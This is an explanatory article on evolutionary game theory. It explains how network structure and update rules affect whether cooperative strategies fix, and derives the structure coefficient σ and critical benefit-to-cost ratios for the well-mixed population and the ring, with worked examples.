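# How network structure affects the fixation of cooperative and reciprocal strategies, and what the structure coefficient measures

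## Games on a network and the chance of taking over

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed it in the 1970s as a tool for biology. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe the two interpretations it has had since. In the genetic interpretation, parents pass strategies to their offspring, and successful types have more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, which uses the same mathematics, people copy whoever seems to be doing well.

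The early theory assumed a well-mixed population, in which any two players are equally likely to meet. But people mostly deal with a few friends, relatives and colleagues, and pick up habits from them. Evolutionary graph theory therefore places each player at a node of a network and lets players interact with and imitate only their neighbours, the players they are linked to. Its central quantity is the fixation probability, ρ, which is the chance that a strategy introduced by one randomly placed player spreads to the whole population.

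### The donation game and its relatives

The simplest game for studying cooperation is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but both players are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

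Four letters describe any game of this shape, with two players and two strategies:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| A defector earns | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The donation game, with R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, is one case of the prisoner's dilemma, which is any game with T > R > P > S. It differs from other prisoner's dilemmas because switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by the same amount, c, whether the partner cooperates or defects, so R + P = S + T. Theorists call this property "equal gains from switching", and much of what follows depends on it.

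The stag hunt and the snowdrift game are milder games, included here for comparison. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together do very well, one who tries it alone gets nothing, and hunting hare brings a small, safe return, so each hunter does best by doing what the partner does. In the snowdrift game, two drivers want a blocked road cleared, and either can do all the shovelling or they can split it, so R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the partner does.

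When the same two players meet many times, a player can decide whether to help based on what the partner did before. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) call this direct reciprocity in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move.

### One step of copying, with five players

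In a network of five people, Ana, Ben and Mia all know one another, Mia also knows Tom, and Tom also knows Zoe. Ana and Ben cooperate and the other three defect, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Each person plays the donation game with every neighbour, and their payoff is the average across those games. Ana earns 2 from Ben and −1 from Mia, an average of 0.5, and Ben also averages 0.5. Mia earns 3 each from Ana and Ben and 0 from Tom, an average of 2. Tom and Zoe earn 0 because all their neighbours defect.

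Payoffs affect how strategies spread only through fitness, the weight a player has when others choose whom to copy. Fitness is usually 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the strength of selection. With δ = 0.1, Ana and Ben have fitness 1.05, Mia has 1.2, and Tom and Zoe have 1.

Under death-birth updating, a random player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. Suppose Mia is the player chosen to update. Her neighbours are Ana and Ben, who are cooperators with fitness 1.05 each, and Tom, whose fitness is 1, so she becomes a cooperator with probability 2.1/3.1, or 0.677. If payoffs had no effect, the probability would be two thirds. Mia's own payoff is the highest in the population, but it doesn't help her keep her strategy because only her neighbours' fitness affects which strategy she copies.

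If Ana is drawn instead, she chooses between Ben and Mia, and copies Mia, who has the higher payoff, with probability 0.533. Ben also copies Mia with probability 0.533 if he is drawn. Drawing Tom or Zoe changes nothing, because they have only defectors to copy. Overall, the cooperators gain a member with probability 0.135 and lose one with probability 0.213. Without payoffs, those probabilities would be 0.133 and 0.200, so in this arrangement the game slightly hurts the cooperators overall.

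Birth-death updating reverses the order. A player is first chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and then passes its strategy to a random neighbour. Mia's success now counts in full, raising her chance of being chosen from 0.2 to 0.226, and two of her three neighbours are cooperators she can convert. Compared with updating without payoffs, the cooperators' chance of gaining a member falls from 0.200 to 0.198, and their chance of losing one rises from 0.133 to 0.151.

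In pairwise-comparison updating, a random player compares payoffs with one random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's strategy with a probability that depends on the gap. A common choice is 1/(1 + e^(−δ × gap)), where the gap is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/2. Players sometimes copy a neighbour who is worse off. For example, Mia would switch to Ana's strategy with probability 0.46, even though Ana's payoff is lower.

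These details determine whether selection can favour cooperation. On regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, weak selection can favour cooperation in the donation game under death-birth updating. It cannot under the other two rules, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends the negative result for birth-death updating to weighted networks in which the weights of each player's ties add up to the same total. Most of the theory of cooperation on networks therefore uses death-birth updating.

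A player's payoffs from its neighbours can be added or averaged. The five-player example averaged them, while *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) adds them. On a regular network, switching between the two is equivalent to changing only δ. On an irregular network, it can change the result, because adding gives well-connected players far larger totals. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2013) shows that averaging can remove the advantage such networks otherwise give to cooperators.

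### Why the population ends uniform

Under all of these rules, players only copy existing strategies, so a strategy that has died out cannot return, and a population in which everyone does the same thing stays that way. If the network is connected, any mixed population has a link between a cooperator and a defector, and there is a small but positive chance that defectors along such links become cooperators one after another until no defectors remain. A finite population will therefore eventually consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors.

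Traulsen and Hauert point out that in games like the snowdrift game, where the rarer strategy earns more, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size. The fixation probability is still defined, but a large population may remain a mixture of both strategies for any realistic length of time.

The natural baseline for judging whether a fixation probability is high or low is its value when payoffs have no effect. If each of the N players starts with a unique label, and anyone who copies a player also takes that player's current label, one label eventually covers the whole population. The N labels' chances of doing so therefore add up to 1 and average 1/N. So a newcomer placed at random has a neutral fixation probability of exactly 1/N, on any connected network and under any of the rules above.

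A player's chance of taking over can differ a great deal from the average, depending on its position. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derive that under neutral death-birth updating this chance is the player's number of neighbours divided by the sum of everyone's. In the five-player example, that gives Mia 0.3, Zoe 0.1 and the other three 0.2 each. Under birth-death updating, Zoe, with her single neighbour, has a chance of about 0.35 and Mia only 0.12, because a player with many neighbours has its strategy replaced more often. The average is one fifth under both rules.

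### Weak selection

Almost all exact results in the field assume weak selection, meaning that δ is so small that only its first-order effect matters. The fixation probability of cooperation then takes the form

ρ = 1/N + δ × (a term that depends on the game and the network),

and the sign of the term in brackets settles whether selection helps or hurts. The attraction is that this term refers only to the neutral process. One asks how strategies would cluster if payoffs had no effect, works out what players would earn in those clusters, and never has to follow the feedback from payoffs to clustering and back.

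Without this simplification, for arbitrary δ, no efficient method can decide which strategy does better on every network unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems most experts believe to be hard have fast solutions. In the weak limit, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of players, as Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) explain in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*.

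The assumption of weak selection is convenient, but it still needs evidence. Nowak and colleagues defend it for humans by arguing that we rarely have everything at stake in one game, which is plausible but is not a measurement. Allen and colleagues provide firmer support from simulations of death-birth updating on several irregular networks of 100 players. They used a fitness cost of 2.5 percent, which an experiment had found for a cooperative behaviour in yeast, and their weak-selection thresholds closely predicted the results.

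The approximation can break down. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 100 × 100 lattice with R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.7 and P = 0. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population drifts almost as if payoffs had no effect, and one strategy soon takes over. At 0.1, the population remains a changing mixture of both strategies, so a theory of which strategy takes over is of little use.

### Beating chance and beating the rival

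"Selection favours cooperation" has two meanings in the literature, and it is not always clear which is intended. The first is that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a neutral newcomer would be (ρ_C > 1/N). The second is that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators (ρ_C > ρ_D). Zhang and colleagues call the first an absolute measure of success and the second a relative one.

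The first comparison concerns a single invasion, while the second concerns the long run. Suppose that players occasionally make a mistake in copying, so rarely that each newcomer takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then alternates between all-cooperate and all-defect, and the ratio of the time it spends in each is ρ_C to ρ_D. This ratio holds exactly only if mistakes introduce cooperators into all-defect populations as often as they introduce defectors into all-cooperate ones. Maciejewski and colleagues show that these rates may differ on irregular networks with summed payoffs, and that 1/N can also be the wrong baseline when newcomers arise from copying errors rather than random placement.

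In the one-shot donation game under weak selection, the two comparisons agree on every network. Allen and colleagues prove this by considering a lone defector in a population of cooperators. The defector withholds b from each partner and saves c. Apart from a constant that everyone receives, which has no first-order effect, the defector is playing a donation game with a benefit of −b and a cost of −c. Reversing both signs reverses the first-order term, so if ρ_C is above 1/N by a small amount, ρ_D is below it by the same amount.

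Other games lack this symmetry, and the large well-mixed population shows why the answers can then come apart. Let γ_j be the chance that cooperation loses a player divided by the chance that it gains one, at the stage when j players cooperate. Traulsen and Hauert derive

ρ_C = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1)) and ρ_D/ρ_C = γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1).

In the first formula γ₁ appears in every product and γ_(N−1) in only one, so the early stages, when cooperators are rare, weigh most. In the second formula each stage counts once. Under weak selection each γ_j falls short of 1 in proportion to the cooperators' payoff advantage at that stage, and the weighting then works out neatly. Beating chance requires cooperators to earn more than defectors when they make up one third of the population:

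R + 2S > T + 2P.

Beating the rival requires them to earn more when they make up one half:

R + S > T + P.

The first condition is called the one-third rule. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Lessard and Ladret proved it for a very wide class of copying processes.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, also give a first-order formula that holds at finite sizes. With 100 players and δ = 0.001, where a neutral newcomer has a chance of 0.0100, it yields these values:

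| Game | R, S, T, P | ρ_C | ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2, −1, 3, 0 | 0.0095 | 0.0105 |
| Stag hunt | 5, 0, 2, 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0094 |
| Snowdrift game (b = 11, c = 8) | 7, 3, 11, 0 | 0.0103 | 0.0109 |

Comparing a strategy's chance of taking over with 1/N and comparing it with its rival's chance give the same answer only in the donation game. In the stag hunt, both kinds of newcomer take over with probability below 1/N, because anyone who deviates from the prevailing strategy does worse. Stag hunters still have a better chance than their rivals, and the population spends slightly more of its time hunting stag. In the snowdrift game, both kinds of newcomer take over with probability above 1/N, but defectors have the better chance, so selection appears to favour cooperation by the first comparison and defection by the second.

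The comparison with chance also depends on the order in which the limits are taken. The inequalities above apply when δ shrinks first and the population grows afterwards. Sample and Allen prove that if the population grows first, at a small but fixed δ, beating chance requires both S > P and R + S > T + P (ties aside), while the condition for beating the rival does not change. The cooperators in the snowdrift example narrowly beat chance in the table, but they do not meet this requirement.

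On a general network, the two comparisons require different information about the network. The σ rule, σR + S > T + σP, determines only whether a strategy is more likely to take over than its rival. For the comparison with 1/N, Zhang and colleagues prove a condition that depends on how strategies cluster among triples of players as well as pairs. The term for triples is multiplied by S + T − R − P, which is zero in the donation game, so pairs are enough there.

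## The structure coefficient and the well-mixed population

In a large well-mixed population, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when R + S > T + P. On a network the four payoffs no longer count equally, because players who copy their neighbours tend to end up next to others with the same strategy. One might expect every network to need its own complicated condition. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that a single number is enough. Under weak selection, cooperation is more likely to take over than defection if and only if

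σR + S > T + σP.

The number σ is the structure coefficient. It depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the rate of copying mistakes, but not on the payoffs. Anyone who knows σ for a network can therefore answer the question for any game with two players and two strategies, including the donation game, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

Tarnita and colleagues state the theorem for populations in which copying mistakes keep both strategies present. They define selection as favouring cooperation if cooperators make up more than half the population on average over a long time. Allen and Nowak (2014) show in *Games on graphs* that this condition is equivalent to ρ_C > ρ_D when mistakes are very rare.

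### Why one number is enough

The proof first shows that the effect of weak selection is a weighted sum of the four payoffs, and then that only two of the four weights are independent. The ratio of those two weights is σ.

The five-player network from the previous section shows where the weighted sum comes from. When Mia updates, she copies Ana, Ben or Tom. Ana and Ben are cooperators who earn (R + S)/2 on average, and Tom is a defector who earns P. Mia's chance of becoming a cooperator is therefore

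(2 + δ(R + S)) / (3 + δ(R + S + P)),

which for small δ is approximately

2/3 + δ(R + S − 2P)/9.

The second term multiplies each payoff by a fixed number and never multiplies two payoffs together. This happens at every copying step, because δ enters the model only as a multiplier of payoffs, so a term with one factor of δ has exactly one payoff in it. Fixation probabilities follow from the probabilities of single steps by adding, multiplying and dividing, and these operations preserve the pattern. Without selection, ρ_C and ρ_D are both 1/N. Their difference under weak selection is therefore

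ρ_C − ρ_D = δ(w₁R + w₂S + w₃T + w₄P),

apart from terms in δ² and higher. The weights w₁ to w₄ depend on the network and the update rule.

Now suppose that someone swaps the names of the two strategies, so that every cooperator becomes a "defector" and every defector a "cooperator". R and P change places in the payoff table, and so do S and T. The players behave exactly as before, so ρ_C and ρ_D exchange values and their difference changes sign. For any payoffs at all, then,

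w₁P + w₂T + w₃S + w₄R = −(w₁R + w₂S + w₃T + w₄P).

The two sides can agree for all payoffs only if each payoff has the same coefficient on both sides. For R this means w₄ = −w₁, and for S it means w₃ = −w₂. The difference becomes

ρ_C − ρ_D = δ[w₁(R − P) + w₂(S − T)].

If w₂ is positive, dividing by it and setting σ = w₁/w₂ gives the condition for cooperation known as the σ rule: σ(R − P) + S − T > 0.

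### The assumptions and the sign

The proof makes two assumptions about the update rule. The first, smoothness, is that the probability of each copying step is a differentiable function of δ at δ = 0. Death-birth, birth-death and pairwise-comparison updating all satisfy this. A rule by which players always copy their most successful neighbour does not, because the smallest difference in payoff decides the outcome however weak selection is.

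The second assumption is symmetry, which means the update rule distinguishes between the strategies only by their payoffs. It fails if people copy a cooperator more readily than an equally successful defector, or if copying mistakes produce one strategy more often than the other.

Neither assumption requires the network to be regular or fixed. Tarnita and colleagues also apply the theorem to a population in which each player has a trait, such as a marking, and plays only with others who share it. Offspring occasionally differ from their parents in this trait. In the version with a single trait that changes in small steps, σ can reach 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

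Dividing by w₂ is valid only if w₂ is positive. If w₂ is zero, σ is infinite and the condition becomes R > P. If w₂ is negative, the division reverses the inequality, and the σ rule gives the wrong answer for every game. Tarnita and colleagues exclude negative values with a test game in which a cooperator earns 1 from meeting a defector and all other payoffs are 0. In this game ρ_C − ρ_D is δw₂, so a negative w₂ would mean that selection works against cooperation, the only strategy that earns anything.

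A donation game with b = c is an equivalent test. Each cooperator hands c to the partner, so R = P = 0, S = −c and T = c, and the difference is −2cδw₂. The weight w₂ is positive if selection works against players who give their payoff away. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) proves that, under birth-death updating with averaged payoffs and ties of equal strength in both directions, cooperation never has the advantage when b ≤ c.

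An update rule in which players prefer to copy neighbours who are doing badly fails the test. Compared with ordinary copying, w₁ and w₂ both change sign, so their ratio σ stays the same, but selection favours the opposite strategy. We therefore need the sign of w₂ as well as σ to tell which strategy selection favours. For all the usual update rules, w₂ is positive.

Tarnita and colleagues also tested the rule by simulation. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S and T, which reduces the rule to T < S + σ. A straight line of slope 1 should then separate the games in which selection favours cooperation from the rest when T is plotted against S. They found such a line on an irregular random network of ten players with an average of two neighbours each. Its intercept on the T axis gave σ = 1.636 under death-birth updating and 0.559 under birth-death updating, with players adopting a random strategy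 in 5 percent of updates.

The theorem shows that σ exists but not how to calculate it, as McAvoy and Wakeley (2022) point out in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*. They provide a general method, in which most of the work is solving one linear equation for each pair of players, or 4,950 equations for a network of 100. The method also covers games whose payoffs depend on a player's position, which need more than one coefficient.

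### What the size of σ means

Players earn R or P when they meet someone with the same strategy, and S or T when they meet someone with the other strategy. In the σ rule, σ is the weight on same-strategy encounters relative to different-strategy ones.

For games in which mutual cooperation pays better than mutual defection, *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) rewrites the rule as

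σ > (T − S)/(R − P).

The left side now depends only on the population and the right side only on the game. If R = 1 and S = P = 0, the right side equals T, so selection favours cooperation only if T, the temptation to defect, is less than σ.

When σ = 1, both kinds of encounter count equally and the condition is R + S > T + P. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either strategy would make the same comparison. In games where each player does best by matching the partner, economists call the strategy with the larger sum risk-dominant.

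When σ is above 1, encounters between players with the same strategy count for more than encounters between players with different strategies. Selection can then favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators do better with each other than defectors do with each other. When σ is below 1, the reverse holds, and selection can favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm someone else. When σ = 0, only encounters between different strategies matter, and the condition is S > T.

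Tarnita and colleagues interpret σ as the degree to which players meet their own kind more often than the other kind. Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak (2009), in *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, make this exact for populations in which everyone competes with everyone else to be copied. Over a long run without selection, they average the number of encounters that cooperators have with other cooperators and the number that they have with defectors, weighting each moment by the number of defectors present. σ is the ratio of the first average to the second.

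The calculation is short for four well-mixed players who rarely make copying mistakes. Each cooperator's meeting with another player counts as one encounter, so a pair of cooperators contributes two.

| Cooperators present | Relative time spent | Encounters with cooperators × defectors present | Encounters with defectors × defectors present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
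| 3 | 4 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Multiplying by the time spent and adding up gives 36 for encounters with cooperators and 72 for encounters with defectors, so σ = 0.5.

On networks where players copy only their neighbours, σ reflects whom a player competes with as well as whom it meets, so this interpretation does not carry over directly. Allen and Nowak consider networks that look the same from every position. Without selection, birth-death and death-birth updating produce the same clustering on these networks, so players meet others with their own strategy equally often under both rules. But σ generally differs, because cooperators need to earn more than their immediate neighbours, who benefit directly from their help, under birth-death updating, and more than their neighbours' neighbours under death-birth updating.

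### From σ to the critical ratio and back

In the donation game, R − P = b − c and T − S = b + c. The σ rule therefore becomes σ(b − c) > b + c, or

(σ − 1)b > (σ + 1)c.

If σ is above 1, dividing by (σ − 1)c shows that selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the critical ratio

(b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

Solving for σ gives a formula of the same shape:

σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1).

The critical ratio rises steeply as σ approaches 1. It is 2 when σ = 3, 3 when σ = 2, 5 when σ = 1.5 and 21 when σ = 1.1. As σ grows without limit, the critical ratio falls towards 1, where selection favours any help whose benefit exceeds its cost.

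If σ is 1, the condition is 0 > 2c, which no costly act can meet. If σ is between 0 and 1, dividing by σ − 1 reverses the inequality, and the condition becomes b/c < (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), where the right side is negative. Allen and colleagues explain that a negative critical ratio means selection cannot favour cooperation but does favour spite if the harm is large enough compared with the cost.

Tarnita and colleagues point out that anyone who has found the critical ratio for the donation game can use the second formula to calculate σ, and then apply σ to every other two-strategy game on the same network. The donation game is often much easier to solve because it does not require the probability that three players share a strategy.

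It may seem odd that such a special game contains enough information. The reason is that the difference ρ_C − ρ_D depends on only two combinations of payoffs, R − P and S − T. Any game can therefore be matched with a donation game that has the same values of both:

b = ½[(R − S) + (T − P)] and c = ½[(T − R) + (P − S)].

Here, b is what a player gains when the partner switches to cooperation, averaged over the player's own two strategies, and c is what a player loses by switching to cooperation, averaged over the partner's two strategies. Under weak selection, the game and its matching donation game have the same difference between ρ_C and ρ_D on every network.

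The earlier snowdrift game has R = 7, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 0. Switching to cooperation costs 4 if the partner cooperates and gains 3 if the partner defects, so the average cost is 0.5. The partner's cooperation is worth 4 to a cooperator and 11 to a defector, so the average benefit is 7.5. The matching donation game therefore has b/c = 7.5/0.5 = 15, and selection favours cooperation in the snowdrift game wherever the critical ratio is positive and below 15. *The resource cost of cooperative invasion* (2026) uses the same conversion to apply donation-game thresholds to other games.

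The matching game reproduces only the comparison between the two strategies. It leaves out R + P − S − T, which is zero in every donation game. Swapping the strategies' names reverses the sign of ρ_C − ρ_D but leaves this quantity unchanged, so it cannot affect that difference, although it does affect ρ_C and ρ_D separately. It also affects whether a mixture of strategies can persist and whether a common strategy can resist invaders. Tarnita and colleagues note that such questions require the full payoff table.

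### The complete network

A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) derives the condition for this case in a few lines.

Suppose that j of the N players cooperate. A cooperator's partners are the other j − 1 cooperators and the N − j defectors. A defector's partners are all j cooperators and the other N − j − 1 defectors. Their average payoffs are

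π_C = [(j − 1)R + (N − j)S]/(N − 1) and π_D = [jT + (N − j − 1)P]/(N − 1).

As before, the ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of γ₁ to γ_(N−1), where γ_j is the chance that cooperation loses a player divided by the chance that it gains one. Under pairwise-comparison updating, γ_j equals e^(−δ(π_C − π_D)). Multiplying these factors adds up their exponents, so cooperation has the better chance if π_C − π_D is positive when summed over j from 1 to N − 1. The sum is

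½[(N − 2)R + NS − NT − (N − 2)P].

Dividing by N/2 turns the requirement that this be positive into the σ rule, with

σ = (N − 2)/N.

For four players this gives 0.5, as in the table above. Tarnita and colleagues report the same σ for death-birth and birth-death updating. The choice of update rule matters much less here than on other networks because every player is a neighbour of every other player.

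On the complete network, σ is always below 1. Antal and colleagues attribute this to players not playing against themselves, which leaves a cooperator with one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. If players also played against themselves, σ would be exactly 1 at any population size. σ approaches 1 as the population grows, from 0.9 for 20 players to 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000.

With N = 20, the condition for cooperation in the donation game is 0.9(b − c) − c > b, which simplifies to

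−0.1b > 1.9c.

The left side is negative whenever b > 0 and the right side is positive whenever c > 0, so selection never favours cooperation. Each cooperator incurs the cost c and can receive help from j − 1 others, while each defector incurs no cost and can receive help from j. At every stage, cooperators' payoff is therefore lower than defectors' by c + b/(N − 1), which is 1.16 when b = 3 and c = 1. The gap widens as b increases. Under pairwise comparison with δ = 0.1 and c = 1, a lone defector is 9 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator when b = 3, and 134 times as likely when b = 30.

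The critical ratio is −(N − 1) in general, so for 20 players it is 1.9/(−0.1) = −19. For three players it is −2, the value Allen and colleagues list for the triangle. In a group of 20, selection favours paying a cost of 1 to harm a partner if the harm is more than 19. A spiteful player harms everyone else but never itself, so it can end up with a higher payoff than the others despite the cost. In a large population the required harm is very large, and selection favours neither cooperation nor spite in any realistic donation game.

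The result for cooperation holds beyond weak selection in some models. Antal and colleagues prove that under pairwise comparison, the same condition determines which strategy is more common in the long run at any strength of selection and any rate of copying mistakes. In the standard model, where fitness is 1 + δ × payoff, the condition is guaranteed to do so only when selection is weak.

### A coordination game with the same σ

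A σ of 0.9 rules out cooperation in the donation game, but the same 20 players may still cooperate in other games, such as coordination games, which are games with R > T and P > S. The stag hunt is one example. Suppose a stag is worth 5 to each of two hunters and a hare is worth h, so that R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = h.

As long as h is below 5, everyone is better off if all hunt stag, which makes stag hunting the Pareto-efficient convention. It is also the riskier choice. Someone who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2.5 from hunting stag and h from hunting hare, so hare hunting is risk-dominant if h is above 2.5. The σ rule for this game is 5σ > h + σh, or

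h < 5σ/(1 + σ).

With σ = 0.9, selection favours stag hunting if a hare is worth less than 2.37. If a hare is worth 2, as in the earlier example, a lone stag hunter is about twice as likely to take over as a lone hare hunter under pairwise comparison with δ = 0.1. If a hare is worth 3, a lone hare hunter is 3.3 times as likely to take over as a lone stag hunter, even though each member earns 5 in a population of stag hunters and 3 in a population of hare hunters. Selection would favour stag hunting in that case only if σ exceeded 1.5, which is impossible on a complete network.

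Population size matters when h is just below 2.5. With a hare worth 2.4, stag hunting is risk-dominant, but selection favours it only if there are more than 26 players. Antal and colleagues give another example, a snowdrift-type game with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1. Selection favours cooperation with more than 18 players and defection with fewer, and the two strategies are equally successful with exactly 18.

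The table compares the σ that each of these games requires with the value of 0.9 for 20 well-mixed players.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Cooperation requires σ above | Strategy favoured when σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2, −1, 3, 0 | 2 | Defection |
| Stag hunt, hare worth 2 | 5, 0, 2, 2 | 0.67 | Cooperation |
| Stag hunt, hare worth 3 | 5, 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 | Defection |
| Snowdrift game (b = 11, c = 8) | 7, 3, 11, 0 | 1.14 | Defection |
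| Example of Antal and colleagues | 10, 3, 11, 1 | 0.89 | Cooperation |

A network with a very high critical ratio has a σ just above 1, so it behaves much like a large well-mixed population, where selection favours cooperation in any game with R + S > T + P. The high ratio therefore does not mean that the network suppresses cooperation in general, as Allen and colleagues point out for several measured social networks.

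Antal and colleagues note that in coordination games under strong selection, newcomers playing either strategy almost always fail, so the population can keep the less favoured strategy for a very long time.

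## The ring

On a ring, N players sit in a circle and each has two neighbours. The approximation that Ohtsuki and colleagues use for other regular networks fails when players have only two neighbours, but the ring's fixation probabilities can be derived exactly by hand. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) did this for several update rules in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, adding up each player's payoffs from its two neighbours. Averaging the payoffs instead would be equivalent to halving δ.

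### One block, two edges

Suppose one cooperator appears among defectors. A strategy can spread only to adjacent players, so the cooperators always form a single unbroken block. Players away from the block's two edges have only neighbors with their own strategy to copy. The number of cooperators therefore changes only when a player next to an edge updates, and then only by one.

On most networks, one has to track exactly who cooperates, which for 20 players means about a million possible arrangements. On the ring, it is enough to track the length of the block of cooperators, which has only 21 possible values. This length follows a walk on the numbers from 0 to N that starts at 1 and stops at either end. The formulas for ρ_C and ρ_D/ρ_C in the well-mixed population still apply, with new values of γ_j, the chance that a block of j members shrinks divided by the chance that it grows.

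Near one edge of a long block, the players are arranged like this:

… C₃ C₂ C₁ | D₁ D₂ D₃ …

Under death-birth updating, the block grows here if D₁ updates and copies C₁. The other neighbour D₁ could copy is D₂. C₁ earns R from C₂ and S from D₁, while D₂ earns P from both sides, so the contest is between R + S and 2P. D₁ becomes a cooperator with probability

(1 + δ(R + S)) / (2 + δ(R + S + 2P)) ≈ 1/2 + δ(R + S − 2P)/4.

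The block shrinks if C₁ updates and copies D₁ rather than C₂. C₂ earns 2R and D₁ earns T + P, so C₁ becomes a defector with probability of about

1/2 + δ(T + P − 2R)/4.

C₁ and D₁ are equally likely to update. The block is therefore more likely to grow than to shrink if R + S − 2P exceeds T + P − 2R, or

3R + S > T + 3P.

This is the σ rule with σ = 3, so the critical ratio is (3 + 1)/(3 − 1) = 2. According to Nowak and colleagues, no other regular network has a larger σ under death-birth updating. A large star, where players also have about two neighbours on average, has a σ of 1.

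### Why the edge can favour cooperators

In the donation game, C₁ earns b − 2c and D₁ earns b. Each has one cooperating neighbour, but only C₁ helps its own two neighbours, at a cost of c each. D₁ would always have the advantage if the two competed directly. Under death-birth updating they never do, because whenever one is a candidate to be copied, the other is the one copying.

When D₁ updates, C₁ and D₂ compete for its place. C₁ has one cooperating neighbour, C₂, and D₂ has none. When C₁ updates, C₂ and D₁ compete for its place. C₂ has two cooperating neighbours and D₁ has one. In both contests, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival and pays 2c, so its payoff is higher by b − 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator wins D₁'s place by 1 to 0 and C₁'s place by 4 to 3.

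Ohtsuki and Nowak also let players copy their neighbours on the ring but play the game with the whole population. The cooperators still form a block, but σ falls to (N − 2)/N, its value in a well-mixed population. Clustering does not help cooperators here unless their help also goes to their neighbours.

### Short blocks and the exact value of σ

The contests are different when there are only one or two players of either kind. A lone cooperator earns 2S because it has no cooperating neighbour, and it always becomes a defector if it updates. In a block of two cooperators, C₂ is at the other edge, so it earns R + S instead of 2R. If only two defectors are left, D₂ earns T + P instead of 2P, and a lone defector earns 2T.

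Under weak selection, γ_j falls short of 1 by δ times the amount in the middle column. If that amount is positive, the block tends to grow.

| Cooperators in the block | Tendency to grow | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S − P | −1 |
| 2 | (2R + 2S − T − 3P)/2 | −0.5 |
| 3 to N − 3 | (3R + S − T − 3P)/2 | 1 |
| N − 2 | (3R + S − 2T − 2P)/2 | −0.5 |
| N − 1 | R − T | −1 |

Cooperation has the better chance of taking over if these amounts have a positive sum over all lengths from 1 to N − 1. The middle row applies to N − 5 lengths, and the sum is

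½[(3N − 8)R + NS − NT − (3N − 8)P].

Dividing by N/2 gives the σ rule with

σ = (3N − 8)/N.

For N = 20, σ is 52/20 = 2.6, and the critical ratio is 3.6/1.6 = 2.25. With b = 3 and c = 1, the block tends to grow at 15 of the 19 lengths, and the sum is 15 − 3 = 12. At δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability about 0.053 and a lone defector with probability about 0.047, compared with 0.05 for a neutral newcomer. Selection also favours stag hunting when a hare is worth 3. Both results are reversed when the 20 players are well mixed.

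The critical ratio on a ring of N players is 2 + 4/(N − 4), which is 6 for five players, 2.67 for ten and 2.04 for a hundred. With four players, σ is 1 and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation, because the two players who could be copied sit opposite each other and have the same two neighbours. They therefore receive the same help, and if only one of them cooperates, its payoff is lower by the cost of the help it gives.

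These values assume that newcomers are so rare that one block takes over or disappears before another forms. In simulations of rings, Tarnita and colleagues found that σ falls as copying mistakes become more common.

### Birth-death updating and rules in between

Under birth-death updating, the block grows at an edge if C₁ is chosen to spread its strategy and D₁ is the neighbour that receives it. It shrinks if D₁ spreads its strategy to C₁. The two boundary players now compete directly, C₁ with payoff R + S and D₁ with T + P, and the payoffs of C₂ and D₂ no longer matter. On a large ring the condition is therefore R + S > T + P, and σ = 1, as on other large regular networks under this rule. In the donation game, C₁ and D₁ each receive b from one cooperating neighbour, so C₁ is behind by 2c however large b is. With the corrections for short blocks, σ is (N − 2)/N, the same as in a well-mixed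 population of that size.

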